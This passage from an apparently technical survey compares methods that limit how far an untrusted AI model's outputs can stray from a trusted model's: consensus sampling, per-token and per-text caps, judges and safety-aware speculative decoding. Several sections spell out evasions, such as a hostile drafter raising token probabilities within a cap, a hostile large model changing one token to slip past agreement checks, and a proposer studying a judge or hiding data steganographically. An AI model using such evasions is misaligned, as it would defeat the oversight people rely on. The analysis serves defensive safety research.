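The table compares three methods, each with a cap of 10. The trusted model gives a correct answer with probability 0.2 and a harmful one with probability 0.001. For consensus sampling, the helpful model gives the same correct answer with probability 0.9, the same harmful answer with probability 0.001, and the same wrong answer otherwise. The hostile model always proposes the harmful answer.

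| Method | Success with a helpful model | Harm with a hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 10 trusted answers | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 trusted answers | Over 0.999 | 0.010 |
| Consensus sampling, 10 rounds | 0.65 | 0.010 |

Consensus sampling gains the least here because it uses only the models' probabilities and ignores any judgment the more capable model could make about which answer is right. But it doesn't require deciding which of the two models to trust.

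With two models, a hostile one can force the system to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the other would write. Limiting abstention requires a majority of safe models whose output distributions overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. Bringing this bound below one percent requires 44 rounds, which raises the cap to 44.

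Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with an image model. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each of its images. In 30 trials, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained in 37 percent of trials with one round and in none with four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source was deliberately easy to detect. Separately trained language models can overlap very little on long texts.

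Agreement also doesn't protect against mistakes the models share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer test questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5 percent of the time on the competition problems in MATH-500, but only 76.9 percent of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work less well against jailbreaks, some of which work on many models, than against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models.

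*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities and outputs the one with the most support among the models that rate it highest. For a safe majority, the paper bounds the risk by

R × μ + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models, Z is the chance that a round accepts an answer, and ρ is the chance that the fallback outputs something harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible, which requires Z × R to be large. With three models, three rounds and Z = 0.1, the system uses the fallback 73 percent of the time, and the theorem sets no limit on ρ. In the paper's experiments the new version was safer and more useful than the original, but the guarantee is weak exactly when the original would usually abstain.

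### Caps on long texts

All three constructions apply the cap to the whole answer, whereas relaxed acceptance rules apply it to each token, so the caps multiply as the answer gets longer. Hibana's default cap of e^0.5 (about 1.65) per token becomes e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) after 100 tokens.

That number reflects a real risk, not only a weakness of the proof. Suppose each token in a particular 100-token passage has a probability of 0.6 under the trusted model. The trusted model would write the passage about once in 10^22 attempts. If a hostile drafter raises each probability to 0.99, which the cap allows, the system writes it about one time in three.

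To keep the cap on a 100-token text at 10, the system must limit each token to a factor of 1.023, which is close to an exact rule. The operator could instead set a budget for the whole text. If the system applies the e^0.5 rule at no more than four positions and an exact rule everywhere else, the cap on the text is e^2, or about 7.4. This holds even if the drafter chooses the four positions as it goes, because the product of the caps never exceeds e^2 on any path.

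Applying consensus to each token has the same problem. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) combines models by taking the smallest probability they give to each token and rescaling. If the overlap is 0.7 at each position, rescaling can make a token up to 1.43 times as likely, and a 100-token text up to 3 × 10^15 times as likely. Without rescaling, no text would become more likely, but the system would reach the end of a 100-token text only about three times in 10^16. The method must also abstain where the models share no continuation. In one test, this happened inside or just after the name of an animal.

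Repeated answers are less of a problem than repeated tokens. Suppose each answer has a cap of 10 and the trusted model's chance of a harmful answer is at most one in a million, whatever came before. Over 1,000 answers, the chance of any harmful one is then at most 1,000 × 10 × 0.000001, or one percent. This bound grows in proportion to the number of answers because each harm is contained in one answer. If the untrusted model assembles a harm from harmless-looking pieces across many answers, such as a secret spread over a long conversation, the caps multiply again. MIRI's summary likewise warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

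A cap that grows with length can still be useful against one particular text. In VALID, a method that Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, designed to keep chatbots on topic, a capable model writes the whole answer. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted topic, also assigns the answer a probability. The system accepts the answer if the capable model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the number of tokens and k is a setting. After T failed attempts, it abstains. The probability of any answer y is then at most

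2^(kN) × T × G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability for y. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so a jailbreak can't affect the bound.

Suppose the rule allows a factor of 4 per token, and the guide gives each token of an off-topic text a probability of 0.01. With one attempt, the bound on the probability of a 100-token text is (4 × 0.01)^100 = 0.04^100, which is practically zero. But if there are 25^100 such texts, their bounds add up to 1, which doesn't rule out an off-topic output. Emde and colleagues certify the most likely single response in a sample of forbidden ones because they can't compute the total over all forbidden responses. An operator who fears any working attack code, rather than one known program, needs that total.

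### Setting the cap from data

Multiplying the trusted model's harm rate by the cap gives the worst case, in which all the extra probability goes to harmful answers. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid assuming the worst case by measuring where the extra probability goes. Their output distribution is proportional to min(q(y), b × p(y)), where q is the capable model, p is the safe one and b is an adjustable parameter. With b = 1, this is the distribution that consensus sampling with two models approaches as the number of rounds grows.

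To choose b, the operator collects outputs from the safe model and labels the failures. For each candidate value, the method weights every labeled output by how much more likely the new system is than the safe model to produce it. It adds a penalty for the possibility that the next output is a failure, then raises b until the estimated failure rate would exceed the operator's limit. The chosen system's average failure rate is provably close to or below that limit. How far it can exceed the limit depends on how much b would change if one labeled output were different.

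Prinster and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task modeled on protein design, in which some sequences are infeasible. Without a limit, over 80 percent of the model's proposals became infeasible. Limits above 60 percent gave slightly better final designs than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts.

The method is less suited to preventing rare catastrophes. With 1,000 labeled outputs, the penalty alone is about one in a thousand, so the method can't support a stricter limit. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so a capable model that behaves badly on one prompt in 10,000 could still satisfy it.

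### Checking instead of reproducing

Every cap in this section treats an answer as suspicious if the trusted model would rarely write it. The main objection is that good answers are often of this kind. A model may be far from able to find the two prime factors of a large number, yet easily able to multiply them to check. If the trusted model would guess the factors once in 10^30 attempts, a cap of 1,000 still excludes them almost completely, while a judge can accept them with complete confidence. On this view, the operator should use the trusted model to assess answers and stop asking whether that model could have written them.

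The argument is correct wherever a check has no errors. A checker that multiplies the proposed factors rejects every wrong pair, however cleverly the untrusted model chose it. But a check covers only the property it tests. A program can pass all its tests and still send private data to a stranger, and steganography can defeat inspection altogether.

If the judge makes errors, what matters most is its error rate against a proposer that looks for them. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one percent of bad proposals. A proposer that submits independent bad proposals until one passes has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. A proposer that can study the judge in advance needs only one attempt. The one percent rate is a poor guide to this second case because it is an average over proposals that weren't chosen to deceive the judge. No theorem about sampling can give the error rate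 against such a proposer, since a judge's output has no fixed relation to the trusted model's distribution.

Even in an honest system, strong enough selection on a judge's scores favors outputs that the judge overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in best-of-n, in which quality first rises and then falls as n grows, and notes that combining several judges reduces the problem but doesn't end it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger, so it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

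Choosing randomly among candidates, while favoring those with high scores, can work better than always taking the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. With one kind of error in the predicted movements, the model alone completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Always taking the highest-scoring candidate raised this to 48.7 percent. The random choice raised it to 53.0 percent and reduced safety violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. The gain was smaller with another kind of error, and no single setting was best in every case.

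A guarantee for a judge must rest on assumptions about the judge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method that lets a learning agent act freely until a model of its surroundings predicts trouble. Before each action, the system adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if a cautious, trusted policy took over after that action. If the total reaches a fixed budget, the trusted policy acts instead. The agent can therefore do things that the trusted policy never would. Wendl and colleagues prove that the system stays within its budget with high probability, but the proof assumes that the true behavior of the surroundings lies within the model's stated uncertainty. An operator can test that assumption for a robot by taking measurements, but there is no comparable test for a text written to deceive.

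Caps and judges also work well together. Suppose the trusted model writes ten answers, a judge screens them, and the untrusted model chooses among those that pass. If 0.1 percent of trusted answers are harmful and the judge misses five percent of those, the chance of a harmful output is at most 10 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The judge's average error rate applies here because the trusted model wrote the answers without trying to fool the judge. The untrusted model can exploit only the mistakes the judge makes on those ten answers. The drawback is that the system can again produce only what the trusted model could have written.

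### Safety-aware speculative decoding

Some systems build a safety check into speculative decoding. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) let a small, safe model steer a larger one. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to stop partway through a harmful answer, and used it to draft for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that lacked this ability.

The system scores each token by the large model's probability plus a multiple of the difference between the two models' probabilities, then rescales, so its output distribution matches neither model's. A large fixed multiple made the system less useful and a small one left it unsafe, so the system monitors how many drafts pass. On ordinary requests the two models mostly agree, and the system chooses from tokens that both rank highly. On harmful requests the small model tends to refuse while the large one may comply,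 so fewer drafts pass. The system then also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly, such as the start of a refusal, and gives that model more weight.

This made the large model safer and faster, and for one poorly protected model, Vicuna, it worked better than retraining the large model directly. The tests covered users trying to trick the large model, not a hostile large model. A hostile large model could agree with the small one almost everywhere and change one important token. Agreement is measured in groups of seven tokens, so a single mismatch in a group leaves the rate at 86 percent. The system also falls back on the large model's list if that model's top-ranked tokens aren't among those that both models rank highly, so the small model's distribution doesn't limit the output.

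*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety check on the large model. In the main tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafts a segment of text and a 32-billion-parameter model reads it once. That pass yields a quality score and a safety score, the latter computed by a small added network from the large model's internal state. If the safety score is too low, the system deletes the segment, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, and has the drafter write K alternatives. The system then keeps the alternative with the highest safety score.

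If each of K alternatives is safe with probability x, the chance that at least one is safe is 1 − (1 − x)^K. With x = 0.2 and K = 8, that chance is 83 percent. The system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by 15 percent and ran 2.06 times as fast as ordinary decoding on harmless requests.

The formula is the same as for choosing among trusted answers, but here the untrusted component writes the alternatives and the trusted one chooses. "Safe" in the formula means only that the added network gives a high enough score. Extra alternatives from an ordinary drafter help the system find a harmless continuation, but a hostile drafter can use them as more attempts at a harmful continuation that scores well.
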